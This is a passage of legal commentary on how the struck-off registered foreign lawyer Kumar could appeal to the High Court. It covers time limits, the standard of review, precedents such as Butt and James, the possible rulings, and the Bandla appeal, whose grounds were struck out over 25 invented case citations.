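A lawyer does not need permission for this kind of appeal. In solicitors' cases, *Solicitors Act 1974, Section 49* (1974) gives either side the right to appeal a tribunal decision to the High Court. Registered foreign lawyers have a parallel right under paragraph 17 of Schedule 14 to the *Courts and Legal Services Act 1990*. Under both Acts, the High Court may make whatever order it thinks fit.

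The time limit for appealing is 21 days from when the parties receive the written judgment, according to the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal's *Appeals*. If Kumar received his on 25 August, he had until 15 September. The tribunal is not a party to the appeal, so the SRA has to defend the decision.

The order stays in force during an appeal. The Ministry of Justice's *Part 52*, which contains the general rules on civil appeals, provides that an appeal does not suspend a decision unless the court or the tribunal orders it. A lawyer who wins an appeal may therefore have already lost months of work, although Kumar was not working as an RFL when the tribunal heard his case.

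Under rule 52.21, the court must allow the appeal if the tribunal's decision was "wrong" or "unjust because of a serious procedural or other irregularity". For example, a decision could be wrong if the tribunal misread the Code, or unjust if it denied the lawyer a fair chance to answer the charge.

The court normally reviews the tribunal's decision rather than rehearing the case. It takes no oral evidence and considers no new documents unless it orders otherwise. If Kumar now obtained a psychiatrist's report to replace his fit notes, he would have to persuade the judge to admit it. He would also need permission to argue any point he had left out of his appeal notice.

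The SRA can file a notice under rule 52.13 asking the court to uphold the decision for reasons the tribunal did not give. The tribunal explained some of its findings on the AI charge very briefly, and the SRA could use the notice to supply the missing argument.

### How far the court defers to the tribunal

The most similar earlier appeal was by another RFL, Abdul Qayyum Butt, whom the tribunal removed from the register in 2004. Like Kumar, he worked mainly in immigration law, represented himself and faced no allegation of dishonesty. The tribunal had found ten allegations proved. The most serious were that his firm lacked proper supervision and that he had named solicitors as partners when they were not really partners.

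Richards (2006), in *Butt v Law Society*, said the appellant has to show an error. The court gives the specialist tribunal "an appropriate measure of respect" but defers no further than the circumstances warrant. He thought judges could now be more flexible than *Bolton* had suggested. He also described the appeal as a rehearing, which it normally is not under the current rules.

Richards found that the tribunal had wrongly made findings about three supposed partners whom the charge did not cover, and had wrongly treated a late insurance application as misconduct when the Law Society alleged only a breach of the rules. The court corrected both errors but still upheld Butt's removal because the failures of supervision were serious enough to justify it. Richards called the case "a hopeless appeal", and the court ordered Butt to pay the costs although he was living on income support.

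The tribunal's written decision called Butt's approach dishonest, although its chairman had said at the hearing that it made no such finding. Richards proceeded on the chairman's version and asked whether the sanction was right without dishonesty. A judge could treat the loosely written parts of the judgment on Kumar the same way.

The High Court can still change the tribunal's sanctions. In *James*, it replaced three suspensions with striking off, but the SRA had brought that appeal. Jack Grunhut, a solicitor who had hidden from his employer that he had borrowed money from clients, lost his appeal against being struck off. Legal Futures' *Solicitor who misled firm about client loans fails in strike-off appeal* reports that Mrs Justice Lang found nothing wrong or unjust in the tribunal's decision.

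### What the court could examine

Kumar has accepted his conviction, so on the first charge he can challenge little except the sanction. In assessing that charge, the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal said he had misled the regulator. If it was referring to the email of 9 April, a successful challenge to the AI findings would also remove part of its reasoning on the conviction, but that probably wouldn't change the result.

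The tribunal's use of the exceptional-circumstances test, which comes from dishonesty cases, is a more serious problem because it affects both charges. The tribunal said it would have struck him off for either charge alone, but that does not fix the error, since it would presumably have used the same test each time. If a judge agreed that the test was wrong and applied the right one, the conviction would very likely still lead to striking off, but the AI charge might lead only to a suspension.

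On the AI charge, the court could examine the tribunal's reliance on admissions that Kumar had apparently not made. If the tribunal was mistaken, its findings under Principles 2 and 5 and paragraph 1.4 would need other support. The finding under Principle 1 would stand because Kumar accepted that breach, and the finding under paragraph 2.4 would stand because the tribunal gave separate reasons for it.

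The court might well provide the support itself. The facts are agreed, the court can read the documents for itself, and rule 52.21 allows it to draw its own inferences from the evidence. But if it decided that Kumar had not lacked integrity, the case for striking him off over the AI-generated citations would be much weaker.

The other flaws matter less. A fairer test for the medical evidence on the AI charge would help Kumar only if his fit notes could meet it. Resolving the inconsistency over "non-existent" cases could make his conduct look less serious, but it would not undo the findings on *Day* and *Baxendale-Walker*.

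Nothing in the judgment suggests the hearing was obviously unfair. Kumar answered both charges in writing, filed a further statement the day before the hearing and addressed the panel himself. The SRA's barrister asked that he have breaks when needed, and the panel agreed. The brief reasons on integrity could still support a complaint of unfairness, because a lawyer who loses his right to practise should be able to see why.

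### What each ruling would change

The court can uphold the tribunal's order, cancel it or replace it with a different one, such as a suspension. It can also send all or part of the case back to the tribunal.

| Ruling | Effect on Kumar | Effect on later AI cases |
|---|---|---|
| The court upholds striking off on both charges | Stays off the register | The tribunal's approach gains the High Court's authority |
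| It upholds striking off for the conviction and leaves the AI charge undecided | Stays off the register | The tribunal's decision remains the only guide |
| It upholds striking off for the conviction but overturns some or all of the AI findings | Stays off the register | Other lawyers can rely on the ruling |
| It rejects striking off for the conviction but upholds it for the AI charge | Stays off the register | AI misuse without dishonesty can be enough to end a career |
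| It rejects striking off on both charges | Receives a lesser sanction, or the tribunal decides again | Depends on the court's reasons |

Kumar therefore has to succeed on both charges to get back on the register. A judge who begins with the conviction and finds that it justified striking him off can dismiss the appeal without deciding anything about AI. Any comments on the AI charge would then be influential but not binding.

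That would leave several questions open. The panel said it did not want to restrict how other panels of the tribunal decide cases on different facts, but a High Court ruling would bind them. Such a ruling could settle whether a lawyer can break paragraph 1.4 without consciously trying to mislead, whether failing twice to check AI output shows a lack of integrity, and how the Code applies to registered lawyers who are out of practice and defending themselves. A ruling on the sanction would matter most to the solicitors now under investigation, because they would learn from it whether a careless but honest lawyer should expect to be suspended or struck off.

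The court might decide these questions even if it did not have to. The SRA regards the issue as one of "profound public importance", and the tribunal agreed. Under rule 52.23, the High Court can pass an appeal that raises an important point of principle straight to the Court of Appeal. But the conviction makes this an awkward test case, and judges may prefer to wait for one that concerns only AI.

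If Kumar loses in the High Court, he will need the Court of Appeal's permission to go further. He would have to show either that his appeal has a real prospect of success and raises an important point of principle or practice, or that there is some other compelling reason to hear it. *Dentons* took that route, leaving the tribunal in March 2024 and reaching a Court of Appeal hearing two years later. Even if Kumar loses every appeal, he may not be excluded permanently, because the 1990 Act lets a struck-off foreign lawyer apply to the tribunal to be restored to the register.

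### *Bandla*, an appeal with invented cases

An appeal can also fail because of what the lawyer puts in the appeal papers. Venkateshwarlu Bandla, who had run his own firm in London, told the SRA in October 2015 that the firm had insurance when it had none. He left for India the next month without making arrangements for the firm or its clients. The tribunal found him dishonest and struck him off in May 2017. He appealed in October 2024, more than seven years late.

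Bandla said that schizophrenia had left him unable to understand or communicate from August 2015 until February 2024. In the High Court, Mr Justice Fordham accepted that there was some evidence Bandla was ill when he left the country. But the medical evidence had long gaps, and records from 2022 and 2023, when Bandla was back in England and working in a food factory, described his condition as well controlled or stable. Bandla had also changed his account of whether he had received the tribunal's judgment. Fordham refused to extend the time limit, which was enough to end the appeal.

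The SRA had listed 27 cases that Bandla had cited and it could not find. Fordham traced two of them. Bandla had misspelt *Osborn*, a Supreme Court case, as "Osborne", and had attributed *Ghosh*, a Privy Council case, to the House of Lords. (The Law Society Gazette reported that both names were misspelt.) The other 25 did not exist. Bandla had also cited 53 real cases.

Fordham asked Bandla about the first citation on the list, *R (Smith) v Parole Board*, which he had cited for the rule that courts must consider how mental illness affects a person's ability to meet a deadline. The reference belonged to a case with different parties. There are real cases with that name, but they do not appear to support the point. Bandla had told the judge that he had read a judgment he was citing and written the summary himself. When asked about *Smith*, he said he had neither read the judgment nor written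 the summary.

He denied using AI and said he had searched Google for "case law in support of mental health problems". He first said he had not "double-verified" the results, but later accepted that he had never checked them.

Fordham asked why he should not strike out the grounds of appeal as an abuse of the court's process. Bandla replied that his points were sound even if the cases were not real, much as Forey's side later argued in *Ayinde*. Fordham was "wholly unpersuaded". The SRA had pointed out the false cases well before the hearing, and Bandla had neither withdrawn nor explained them. Fordham struck out the grounds, saying the court needed to take "decisive action" to protect its processes.

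*Bandla* shows that a judge is willing to use the power, but not that false citations would defeat an otherwise good appeal, because Bandla's appeal had already failed for lateness. Rule 52.18 separately allows the court to strike out all or part of an appeal notice for a compelling reason. Nothing public suggests that Kumar's appeal papers contain false citations, but if they did, he would have even less excuse than Bandla.

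Fordham ordered Bandla to pay the SRA £24,727.20 in costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winning side, partly to mark the court's strong disapproval of the invented cases. He also refused permission to appeal further.
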